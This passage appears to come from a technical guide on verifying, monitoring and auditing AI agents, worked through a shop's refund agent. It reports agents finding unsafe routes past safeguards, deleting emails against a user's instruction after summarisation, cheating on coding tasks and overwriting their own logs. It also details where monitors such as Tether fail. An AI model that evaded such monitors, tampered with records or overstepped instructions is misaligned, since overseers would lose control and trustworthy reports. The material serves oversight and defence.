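The proof depends on the words "in one indivisible step". Suppose the code instead checks the approval, pays, and then marks the approval as used, in three separate steps, and two copies of the harness send the same request at once. The six steps can happen in 20 orders. In 18 of them, both requests find A7 unused and the customer gets $900. Each step takes milliseconds, so the two requests would rarely overlap, and thousands of tests might miss the fault.

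### True theorems that don't protect the money

Suppose the shop also gives the agent a tool for goodwill credits that calls the payment service directly. The agent pays $450 through the gate and another $450 as a credit. The theorem is still true, because it concerns only the gate's ledger, but the shop has lost $450. To prevent this, the shop must ensure that the payment service accepts requests only from the gate, for example by giving the gate the only working password.

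The rule itself may also be wrong. The gate above never compares amounts, so it would pay $4,500 on an approval for $450, though only once. It would also let the agent use one customer's approval to pay another. If an employee clicks "approve" twice by accident and creates both A7 and A8, the gate will accept both. A buyer who hears only that the refund gate is "formally verified" would not know about these flaws.

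A proof's trusted base is the set of components and assumptions that must be correct for its conclusion to hold in practice. For the refund gate, they include the proof checker, the software that turns the gate's code into a running program, the database that makes the step indivisible, and the system that issues approvals. The money moves at a bank, outside the gate's database, so the shop also relies on the payment service to make exactly one transfer for each ledger entry. Some assumptions are easy to overlook, such as the assumption that a used approval stays marked as used. If the database fails and an engineer restores last night's backup, A7 becomes unused again.

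### Why most proofs leave the model out

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a language model is far too large to verify, since even a small one has a few billion parameters, well beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but the conclusions would no longer apply to the real model. There is also no formula for conduct such as understanding what a customer wants.

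Researchers therefore usually assume that the model may ask for anything, and prove what the gate will let through. This makes the proof robust, but it only limits the harm an agent can do and doesn't ensure that the agent does its job well. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated that result yet, but it is a good reason to measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

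### Tether and labels that follow data

The refund gate handles one kind of tool call. An agent that can run any command on a computer is much harder to control, because one command can start a script that reads a file and sends it across the internet. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for such agents, with machine-checked proofs about the monitor's policy.

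In their main example, a file containing a company's inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. The agent proposes three commands:

| Command | Report's label beforehand | Tether's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report to an outside website | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow, and relabel the report as sensitive |
| Upload the report to the same website | Sensitive | Deny |

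The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that checked each command in isolation would have to treat them the same way. Tether can distinguish them because it labels every file and passes the label on whenever data moves. If the agent first copies the inventory through any number of temporary files, the label follows and the same rule blocks the upload. The agent can still copy and upload a public template.

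To find out what a command does, Tether runs it on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits those actions, the changes take effect; otherwise, Tether discards them.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language with a small core program, or kernel, that checks proofs. The policy has 24 rules, and they proved seven properties of it for every possible starting state and for traces of any length. One property is that an agent that has seen no secret data will never see any. The proof uses induction, as it does for the refund gate. Only two of the 11 kinds of action, reading and receiving from the network, add to what the agent has seen, and the policy forbids both when the data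 is secret. An agent that has seen nothing secret so far will therefore still have seen nothing secret after its next action.

The trusted base is much larger than Lean. It includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the disposable file system, the network proxy, and the translation of recorded events into actions. If the tracing misses a copy, Tether may treat a sensitive file as public even though every theorem remains true. To test this unproved part, the researchers generated random file operations with known results and compared them with what Tether inferred. They also had an agent try to bypass the monitor, which helped them find and fix gaps in the tracing.

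The guarantees also depend on the labels people assign at the start. In the published policy, a file counts as public by default. If the shop forgot to label its customer list, the agent could upload it without breaking a rule.

### How well Tether worked

The researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two collections, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They counted only runs in which Tether could follow every action. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs. It also blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs in the first collection (2.3%) and 69 of 1,372 in the second (5.0%).

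In 57 of these 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to or contacted an undeclared website, and the researchers think Tether was right to flag these actions. The other 17 resulted from cautious assumptions, without which the guarantee would fail. A command that searches every file on a computer also opens the secret ones, and Tether can't determine whether the agent used their contents, so it assumes the agent did.

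For comparison, the researchers tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands. It blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When they gave it Tether's policy, it raised fewer false alarms than Tether (3.5% against 4.7% overall) but blocked only 89.2% of the harmful runs.

Tether's false-alarm rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers adjusted their policy's rules on the benchmark's own recordings until it no longer blocked too many harmless runs. A team using Tether on new kinds of work should expect more false alarms at first. Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in these collections, so even at a 5% false-alarm rate, most of the runs that Tether stops would be harmless.

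The perfect detection rate doesn't reflect major limits on what Tether can check. Tether can't yet follow data through databases or programs that keep running in the background, though it can block them altogether. By the researchers' count, judging 28.2% of runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other required understanding the content. For instance, no rule about where data flows would catch an agent writing malicious code in a file it has permission to edit. Tether also can't enforce a duty, such as paying a refund within 72 hours.

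It would not have stopped the double payment either, because two permitted requests to the payment service break none of its rules, and the researchers leave counting actions for later. Before relying on a verified monitor, the shop needs to check that someone has proved the property it cares about.

### Model checking and its limits

Finding the right invariant takes skill. Model checking avoids this by having a program explore every state that a model can reach. For the faulty three-step gate, a model checker would go through the possible orders of steps and report one that pays twice, which the programmer could then reproduce. But the model has to be small enough to search.

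Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, used this method on a system that decides whether to admit each of an agent's actions, based partly on what the agent has done before. The checker explored about 4.29 billion distinct states of a two-agent model in ten and a half hours and found no violation of 11 invariants. That is far more states than any tester could cover, but the model limits the length of the ledger, and a fault that needs a third agent would not appear in it. Fernandez also provides 73 tests that compare the running software with its specification, because checking the model can't reveal a mistake in the code.

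The protocol issues a single-use token, much like the shop's approvals, for each action it admits. However, the checked properties that Fernandez names concern consistent decisions, waiting periods and the separation of agents. A shop that wants assurance of single use would need to check whether it is one of the 11 invariants.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies proof to skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill is graded UNVERIFIED, DECLARED, TESTED or FORMAL. While a skill is UNVERIFIED, a person must approve every irreversible action. At higher grades, the harness may require approval less often. The FORMAL grade requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill uses only the powers it declares, such as reading files or contacting a website.

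Metere proposes three checks, all of which treat the language model as an adversary that may request anything. The first analyses the skill's scripts without running them, to list every effect they could have. The second establishes that the gate rejects any call outside the declared list. The third searches all sequences of calls up to a fixed length for one that changes something without a matching entry in the log. The harness repeats these checks at startup instead of relying on the supplier, and downgrades the skill to DECLARED if they fail.

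Even at the top grade, the model could reveal confidential information in an ordinary message, since that uses none of the listed powers. A person could also approve something under pressure.

Metere's published software falls short of the theory in two ways. The theory assumes that the script analysis never misses an effect, but the software looks for known patterns in the code and could miss an unfamiliar one. The software also tries every possible sequence of calls, which is practical only for short sequences. With ten declared powers and eight calls, there are about 214 million sequences, which a computer can try. With about 100 calls, which Metere suggests as a typical limit, the number of sequences has 105 digits. A specialised solver might not need to try them all. Anyone who receives a FORMAL skill therefore needs to know how many calls the search covered.

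### Proofs about the physical world

Approvals and payments exist as computer records, but some of the shop's rules concern physical things. If the shop pays refunds only for returned goods, whether a refund was proper depends on what the customer put in the parcel, and a proof about software can't establish that.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way to extend mathematical guarantees to the world outside the computer. The method requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave things out, but it should cover every future effect that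 matters to the specification and err on the side of caution.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson's objection that such guarantees would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that the onboard software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail. Dickson also argued that the proofs would need detailed data about starting conditions and would hold only for short periods.

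Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach just moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove each sequence safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, if a model's only claim is that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and this is true, then every conclusion that follows from it is also true, even though nobody knows the exact temperature. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows for everything the real system might do and possibly more. It also doesn't need complete data about starting conditions. If a guarantee holds only for a short period, an operator could run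 the system for that period and shut it down unless a new guarantee is ready. A monitor could switch to a simpler backup system if observations stopped matching the model.

The reply is right that a guarantee can allow a failure rate above zero, but its examples don't show whether world models can be good enough. One example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, well enough for the robot to beat most people. As the reply acknowledges, nobody has proved how large the simulation's errors can be, so the model is useful but not known to be sound.

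A guarantee that rests on assumptions is a good reason to monitor whether they hold, so one commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was unfair to call monitoring "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The commenter also dismissed useful sound models as infeasible. That objection is harder to answer, because a world model has to be cautious enough to be true but precise enough to permit useful action. For example, a warehouse scale could show that a returned parcel weighs between 1.9 and 2.1 kilograms, but a parcel containing a brick could weigh the same. If the model allows for bricks, the shop can't prove that any refund is proper.

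The largest project based on these ideas, a programme at the British public research funder ARIA, has since changed direction. David Dalrymple, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, led the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that it would broaden from controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's reasons were that AI was advancing faster than expected and that results come sooner in information technology. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

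Nora Ammann later became the programme's director. In May 2026 she wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million meant for training specialised AI models had gone to verification tools instead, and that international agreement to run powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" had become less likely. The programme still aims to model physical systems such as power grids, but its first focus is cybersecurity. Neither document concedes the critics' case, but even Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports the plan's work on verified software.

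### When AI writes the proofs

Writing proofs by hand takes so much labour that few businesses would have considered it for a refund gate. AI is greatly reducing that labour. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the Lean proofs for Tether's policy. They did not have to trust the model, because Lean's kernel checks every step and rejects a faulty proof. Dalrymple argues that a proof is also harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests. A program that handles only the tested cases can pass the tests but can't be proved correct, because a proof has to cover every case.

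A model can still prove the wrong statement. Suppose the shop asks for a proof that no approval funds two payments, and the model defines a payment as a ledger entry marked "settled". If the gate marks every entry "pending", nothing counts as a payment, so the theorem is true but worthless. The kernel would still accept the proof. Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to read those most carefully.

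Experts also write definitions that don't match their proofs. Metere defines a contained skill as one whose trace includes only declared powers, and counts requests that the gate refused. Metere shows that the gate stops every undeclared request. But the model can still make such a request, which appears in the trace even when refused, so the theorem as written doesn't follow. It would follow if the definition counted only actions that the harness carried out. Metere's argument is an informal sketch. A proof checker would have exposed the gap, but a person would still have had to choose the right definition.

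A recipient who can't follow a proof can still examine the statement it proves. The seven properties of Tether's policy, for example, are much easier to review than its 24 rules and long lists of exceptions. For the refund gate, the shop should ask for a second theorem stating that a properly approved refund goes through, which would expose a definition that blocks every payment. The shop can also remove the line that adds approvals to the used list and run the checker again to see whether the proof still passes, which would mean it doesn't depend on that line.

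The recipient also has to know that the proof applies to the software in use. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, since a proof may reach a regulator or customer who had no part in producing it. If the shop changes the gate after the proof is produced, the proof covers only the old version. Rerunning the checks each time the software starts, as Metere proposes, would catch the change, provided the checks read the code about to run.

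The table shows which of the shop's claims suit each method.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands what customers are asking for. | Tests | Requests unlike those in the test |
| The agent promises refunds it can't authorise in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. | Tests | Violations the grader misses, and changes of model or prompt |
| No approval appears twice in the gate's ledger, whatever the model requests. | Proof | Other routes to the payment service, and wrong amounts |
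| Adding a new rule never lifts an existing ban. | Proof | Whether the ban covers the right actions |
| No customer receives two payments on one approval. | Proof for the gate, and tests of the payment service and of every other tool that can move money | Duplicate approvals issued by mistake |
| Files labelled secret never leave the shop's computers. | Proof for the policy, and tests of the software that traces data | Secret files that nobody labelled |
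| Every approved refund reaches the customer within 72 hours. | Proof that the gate accepts valid requests, and tests of the agent and the bank connection | Long outages at the bank |

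## What to record so that questions can be answered later

Once the shop has refunded $450 twice, tests and proofs cannot establish what happened that day. An investigator needs the trace, but programmers usually design traces to help them fix bugs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that such a trace may show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it or whether it contained private data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used standard for tracing software, makes it optional to record the messages sent to a model, including the details of earlier tool calls. A shop that keeps the default settings may therefore have a trace that includes the length of every prompt but not the amount of the refund.

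The shop should therefore start with the questions it expects people to ask, then choose the fields needed to answer them. To find out whether an earlier attempt failed, for example, an investigator needs entries for failed attempts, no matter how much else the log contains.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues turn each of an auditor's five questions into a condition that the record must meet, with two measures for each condition.

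| Condition | Measures | What it requires for the double payment |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | The share of relevant actions with an entry, and the share of necessary fields in those entries | Both payments appear, with their amounts and approvals. |
| Coverage of the whole run | The share of the run's stages in the record, and the total length of the missing ones | Any timeout between the payments appears. |
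| Checkable policies | The share of policies that the record can decide, and the delay between a breach and its discovery | An auditor can check the rule of one payment per approval. |
| Attributable responsibility | The share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them, and the average length of chain recovered | The record links each payment to the agent and the employee who approved it. |
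| Intact evidence | The level of protection against changes, from none to digital signatures, and the time needed to verify it | An auditor can detect later edits. |

Gaps in the record of a run are hard to notice. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected them and prompted the model to send one, but the saved record omitted both the model's reply and the rejection. The harness rejected replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The saved records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate log outside the harness. If the refund harness worked this way, the model could request two payments at once, have them rejected, and then request one,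 and the log would show only the last request.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure can't distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each stage. The shop could also write "no approval requested" instead of leaving a blank.

### Two measures on a refund log

Suppose four actions matter in the double payment, and the shop's log contains the following:

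| Action | Fields needed | Fields in the log |
|---|---|---|
| An employee issues approval A7 | Time, case, amount, employee, approval number | No entry, because the employee used email |
| The agent makes the first payment | Time, case, amount, card, approval number | Time, case, amount, card |
| The agent makes the second payment | Time, case, amount, card, approval number | Time, case, amount, card |
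| The agent writes to the customer | Time, case, recipient, text | Time, case |

Nian and colleagues call their measures of recoverable actions the action coverage rate and record fidelity:

```
action coverage rate = actions with an entry / relevant actions
                     = 3/4 = 75%

record fidelity = average share of needed fields, over actions with an entry
                = (4/5 + 4/5 + 2/4) / 3 = 70%
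```

The missing approval lowers coverage but not fidelity, because fidelity counts only actions that have an entry. The shop therefore needs both figures. A log with an entry for every tool call but no details would have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity.

Neither payment entry contains an approval number, so nobody can tell from this log whether the payments followed the approval rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy requires a field and no relevant entry contains it, nobody can determine from the record whether the policy was followed, however many entries there are. Later analysis can't restore the missing field. In their experiments on text written by several agents, they used hidden statistical marks to attribute about 82% to 87% of the text to the agents that wrote it, without the usual logs. This method could not check whether the agents had followed a policy.

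Their result is slightly too strict, because proving a breach can take less evidence than proving compliance. If both payment entries cited A7, the second payment broke the single-use rule, regardless of when the employee issued the approval. To show that a payment complied, the shop would also need the approval's time, case and amount. A shop that wants to be able to show its agent complied therefore needs a fuller record than someone who only wants to prove a fault.

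The percentages are also a poor guide to what to fix first. Adding the approval number to both payments would raise fidelity from 70% to 83% and reveal whether they shared an approval. Adding the recipient and text to the message instead would raise it more, to 87%, but leave the approval question unanswered. Nian and colleagues don't say what score is good enough, and they haven't yet completed an audit of a working system. They do show that good records need not slow an agent down much, since their tool, which checks and logs each call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

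### Legal categories and relations

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, asks what a record must contain to support a legal finding. The argument covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company or whether delegated authority was valid when an agent used it. It excludes findings about fairness or reliability because they concern patterns across many events.

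For findings within that scope, Janssen argues that the record must contain the legal category of each event and the relation on which the finding depends. Suppose a court asks whether protected customer data left the shop. A log entry might show that the agent sent a file, but the court also needs the relevant categories, namely whether the file contained protected data and whether the recipient was outside the shop. If the court asks whether approval A7 was valid for the first payment, it needs the relation between the two: when the employee issued the approval, what it covered, and whether anyone had withdrawn it before the payment.

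It is harder to establish whether an employee could have stopped the second payment, which came nine seconds after the first. An investigator needs three facts that a log of permitted actions doesn't contain: who had the authority to stop the agent, when they could first have seen that something was wrong, and how long stopping it would have taken.

Janssen goes through four kinds of finding and identifies what a bare log lacks for each. The argument is hard to dispute but close to a truism, since a record can't answer a question that depends on a fact it omits. It is less clear how often real logs omit the necessary facts. An entry with the full text of an email that quotes a customer's card number hardly needs a "payment data" label, and Janssen accepts information in a "functionally equivalent form".

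A planned experiment would test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases. One panel would get a log of actions, another would also get the links between events, and the third would get the links and the legal categories. If the panel with only the log did as well as the third panel on questions about relations, Janssen would consider the criterion false or trivial. The July 2026 report includes no results. Janssen also does not claim that meeting the criterion is enough, since a record that meets it could still be incomplete or false.

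### Two permitted actions and one possible breach

Janssen's main example concerns two agents in one organisation. One is allowed to read a "deal room", which holds confidential information that could move share prices. The other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk, which must not receive that information. Although both agents do only what they have permission to do, the organisation's information barrier has failed if information from the deal room reached the traders.

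Suppose the first agent reads a file about a planned takeover at 10:00 and saves a note in shared memory. The second agent reads the note at 10:20 and tells the traders that the target company's shares look cheap. An ordinary log would record four permitted actions: reading the file, saving the note, reading the note and sending the message. If the log also labels the file as confidential and the traders as barred from seeing it, an investigator has grounds for suspicion. To trace the message back to the file, the investigator also needs entries showing that the note came from the file and that the second agent had the note when it wrote the message.

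Even then, the agent may have taken its opinion from a newspaper. Under the strictest version of the barrier, the message must be the same whatever the deal room contains. Checking this means comparing the message with the one the agent would have sent if the files had been different, which a log doesn't record. A monitor can instead track the data and treat any contact with it as a possible leak, as Tether does with files. This gives a definite answer but raises false alarms.

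The record of where information came from can also have gaps. Janssen lists several places where a harness may not detect information moving, including inside the model, in a summary that discards its sources, and when a person copies something from one screen to another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, notes that the web standard PROV has terms for recording which item was derived from which. Agent records need further terms, for example to show which text influenced the details of a tool call.

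### Eight points where information moves

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, designed a harness that records these links. An agent's information is in four places: the text the model is about to read, the history of the run, long-term memory, and the outside world. The harness makes a record whenever it moves information between these places or passes work to another agent.

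| Transfer | Example | Main contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads a customer's email. | The source, how far to trust it, and a hash of the text |
| Context assembly | The harness puts the refund policy and old notes into the prompt. | Hashes of the rules, tool descriptions and notes |
| Compaction | The harness replaces a long conversation with a summary. | The instructions and identifiers kept or dropped, and a link to the full text |
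| Memory write | The agent notes that a customer prefers store credit. | The note's sources, who wrote it, and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges several notes. | The original notes, limits on their use, and any that are out of date |
| Action | The agent pays $450. | The tool call, the information behind it, the approval, and how often the agent has used that approval |
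| Rollback | The harness returns to an earlier state after a crash. | The state restored, and the effects already made outside |
| Delegation | The agent asks another agent to check for fraud. | The task, data and powers passed on, and the result |

A log of tool calls would not record most of these transfers, but a fault in any of them can lead to a bad payment later. Suppose a customer writes, "Your manager always approves my refunds", and the harness merges this into a note that reads, "Refunds approved for this customer". The note omits that the claim came only from the customer. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which notes lost qualifications of this kind in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

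A rollback could itself cause the double payment because it can make approval A7 appear unused again, just as restoring an old backup can. The design therefore keeps approvals and the number of times the agent has used each one in a separate store that the agent can't change.

After a rollback, the server that runs the model may also keep calculations from the abandoned attempt. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The abandoned text was no longer in the request, so an investigator reading the prompt would have found nothing wrong.

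The records average 524 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. Writing one took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. The checks that take more computation need a language model, for example to decide whether a summary has preserved an instruction in different words.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 simulated multi-step runs. Half contained a fault, with 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault, such as reusing an approval after a rollback or dropping an instruction from a summary.

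| Record | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs in which it identified the step at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace in OpenTelemetry's format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All eight transfers, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All eight transfers, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When the researchers removed the fields that link each output to its inputs, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. When they instead removed the approval and rollback details, it fell to 65.0%.

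The researchers created the faults themselves, and all six kinds occur at transfers that their records describe. A log without a field for dropped instructions could hardly have identified a summary that dropped one. The results are good evidence that investigators can use these fields to locate these faults, but they don't show how many real failures are of these kinds. The design still needs testing on agents in live use.

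### Instructions lost in summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the harness replaces older material with a summary, usually written by a model. This step, called compaction, deserves particular attention because it can remove an instruction that the agent later breaks.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the harness summarised the conversation. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

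Across Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions, or about 75% when a different model judged the same summaries. Wang and colleagues mostly used openly available models and inserted their instructions into long recordings, many stitched together from unrelated conversations. The coding sessions came from people working with a commercial agent, so they are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

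The 81% average combines very different results for different kinds of instruction. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A summary would probably keep "refund this customer" but is more likely to lose "wait for me if the payment times out".

Repeated summaries make this worse, because each one is based on the last. Salle and colleagues also tested agents on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the model had instructions from the harness to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Newer models may do better. The lost rules don't explain why agents began cheating in these tests, because the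 cheating started before the first summary.

An investigator who has only the full conversation could draw the wrong conclusion. If an employee told the agent to wait after a timeout and the agent paid again, it would seem to have ignored the instruction. But if the model had been given a summary that left out the instruction, the instruction wasn't in its input when it made the second payment. The shop needs to keep both the original conversation and the summary, and record which of them were in the model's input before each payment.

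Wang and colleagues reduced the losses by having a model extract the user's instructions into a separate list, which the harness added after each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions. An investigator could also use the list to see which instructions were in force, though the harness should keep the employee's original words in case the extraction was wrong.

### Storage, privacy and retention

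The refund agent's records need little storage. If each case involves 50 transfers, 10,000 cases a month would produce about 262 megabytes of records at 524 bytes each. The full texts need more space, and screenshots need far more. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving the screenshots from a thousand transfers takes between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes.

Privacy is a harder problem. A complete trace is a new store of personal data, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and EU data-protection law requires the shop to justify keeping it. Even records about deletion can contain too much detail. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for logging too much information about people's erasure requests.

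*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping the structure of a trace for the legally required period and deleting its content sooner. The shop might keep amounts, times and approval numbers for several years but delete customers' messages after 90 days, unless a dispute has begun. Engineers could see timings and errors without reading the messages, and auditors could see everything. The shop would log who viewed each trace.

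Under this compromise, if a customer complains after four months that the agent promised a second refund, the shop can't settle the matter from the payment entries. The shop may also still be using a note in the agent's memory from a conversation it has deleted. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping any part of a conversation that contributes to a memory for as long as the memory exists.

A hash can preserve some evidence without preserving the content. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system, now in private pilots, that sorts the fields of each tool call into three groups. If policies need a field and it doesn't identify anyone, the system records it unchanged. If policies need a field that does identify someone, the system records a reduced form, such as the domain of an email address or whether a payee is on an approved list. The remaining fields, such as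 the body of an email, stay on the customer's own system.

Before reducing or removing anything, the system computes a hash of all the original fields and puts it in the record. If someone later produces the originals, an auditor can check that they match the hash. The hash can't restore deleted originals. If the originals are predictable, an outsider may be able to find them by hashing likely values until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashing identifiers with a secret key to prevent this. The reduced fields need testing, since Oswal reports that an early version of one such field still contained the identifier it was supposed to leave out.

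Another option is to encrypt the content and later destroy the key, which leaves the rest of the record in place. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes this method but doesn't claim that it always satisfies EU law. Compliance depends partly on the country and on whether the remaining details could still identify someone.

### A minimum record for the refund agent

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a typical list of fields for compliance: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data used and its sensitivity, the operation, the result of the policy check, and the time. It adds that software should create each record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end. For the refund agent, a reasonable minimum would be:

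| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The time, run, case, tool, amount, card and result, with the payment system's own reference number |
| Was it allowed? | The approval number, its time, case and amount, any withdrawal, how often the agent has used it, the version of the rules, and the result of the check |
| What led up to it? | Every attempt, including refused and timed-out ones, with a request number that stays the same when the harness resends a request |
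| What had the model read? | The source and hash of each text in the prompt, any memories loaded, and each summary with the instructions it dropped |
| Who was involved? | The agent's identity, the employee who approved the payment, and anyone who could have stopped it |
| Which software was running? | The versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness |
| Is the record intact? | A sequence number and the hash of the previous entry |

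Every entry should have the same fields, even when some don't apply. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as one difference between an audit record and a developer's log, where each part of the software records whatever its programmer chose.

An investigator could also use these fields to tell what caused the second payment. If both payments shared a request number, the harness had sent one request twice. If the request numbers differed, the model had probably produced two payment requests, and the investigator could look at the input it had received beforehand.

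Before switching the agent on, the shop can test the list by staging a double payment on a copy of the payment system and giving the log to someone who wasn't involved. Any question that person can't answer will show the shop what it still needs to record.

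## Protecting records against alteration and omission

Suppose the shop's log lists one $450 refund on approval A7, but the customer's bank statement shows two. Either somebody removed the second refund from the log or the harness never recorded it. The shop needs different precautions against each, and must take them before a dispute starts.

### Who could falsify the record

An agent may be able to alter its own log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents log to a simple file that malicious tools or skills can overwrite. An agent with permission to edit files could also damage the log by accident. The obvious defence is to have a separate program write the log to storage the agent can't change.

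An intruder who takes over the shop's server can change anything the server can change. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a design for protected agent logs, is meant only to reveal changes to entries written before the break-in. It can't guarantee that later entries are true.

The operator, here the shop, is the hardest party to guard against because it controls the server, the passwords and the backups. It may also have a reason to alter or omit records, for example to blame the customer or the supplier of the harness.

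Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, storage that only accepts additions, hash chains, and digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### A chain of three refunds

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the previous record. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character hashes, and even a tiny change to a record produces a completely different hash. The table uses invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

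| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00, $450 on approval A7 | None | 3f9c |
| 2 | 10:00:09, $450 on approval A7 | 3f9c | b27e |
| 3 | 10:05:30, $80, no approval needed | b27e | 61d4 |

The hash of record 2 covers both its content and 3f9c, the hash of record 1. If someone changes the amount in record 2 to $45, an auditor who recalculates the hash gets a different value, say 0a58, but record 3 still contains the original hash, b27e. The auditor can tell that something changed, but not what the original amount was. Deleting record 2 would also cause a mismatch, because record 3 would still contain b27e but would now follow record 1, whose hash is 3f9c.

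A hash chain doesn't protect a record until another record follows it. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and a hash chain alone revealed them at every position except the last event. The resulting 90% isn't a general detection rate, because it depends on the positions chosen for the test. The edits also left the later hashes unchanged, whereas a competent forger would recompute them.

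### Rebuilt chains

Calculating a hash requires no secret, so the shop could change record 2, recalculate its hash, put the new hash into record 3, and continue to the end of the log. A month's log has 500,000 records, at 50 per case. Agent Flight Recorder takes 48 microseconds to record each event, and at that speed the shop could rebuild the whole chain in about 24 seconds.

With digital signatures, the recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who copies the log but not the private key can't forge a valid replacement, though the shop can if it controls the key. A secure device that never reveals the key prevents its theft, but the shop could still have the device sign false records.

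Someone else has to hold part of the evidence to protect the log against its own operator. Every evening the shop could send the latest hash to its auditor. If the shop later rebuilt the chain, the new hash wouldn't match the one the auditor held. The auditor doesn't need access to the log, and the hash reveals nothing about customers. The shop could still rewrite a day's records before sending that evening's hash, so sending hashes more often gives better protection.

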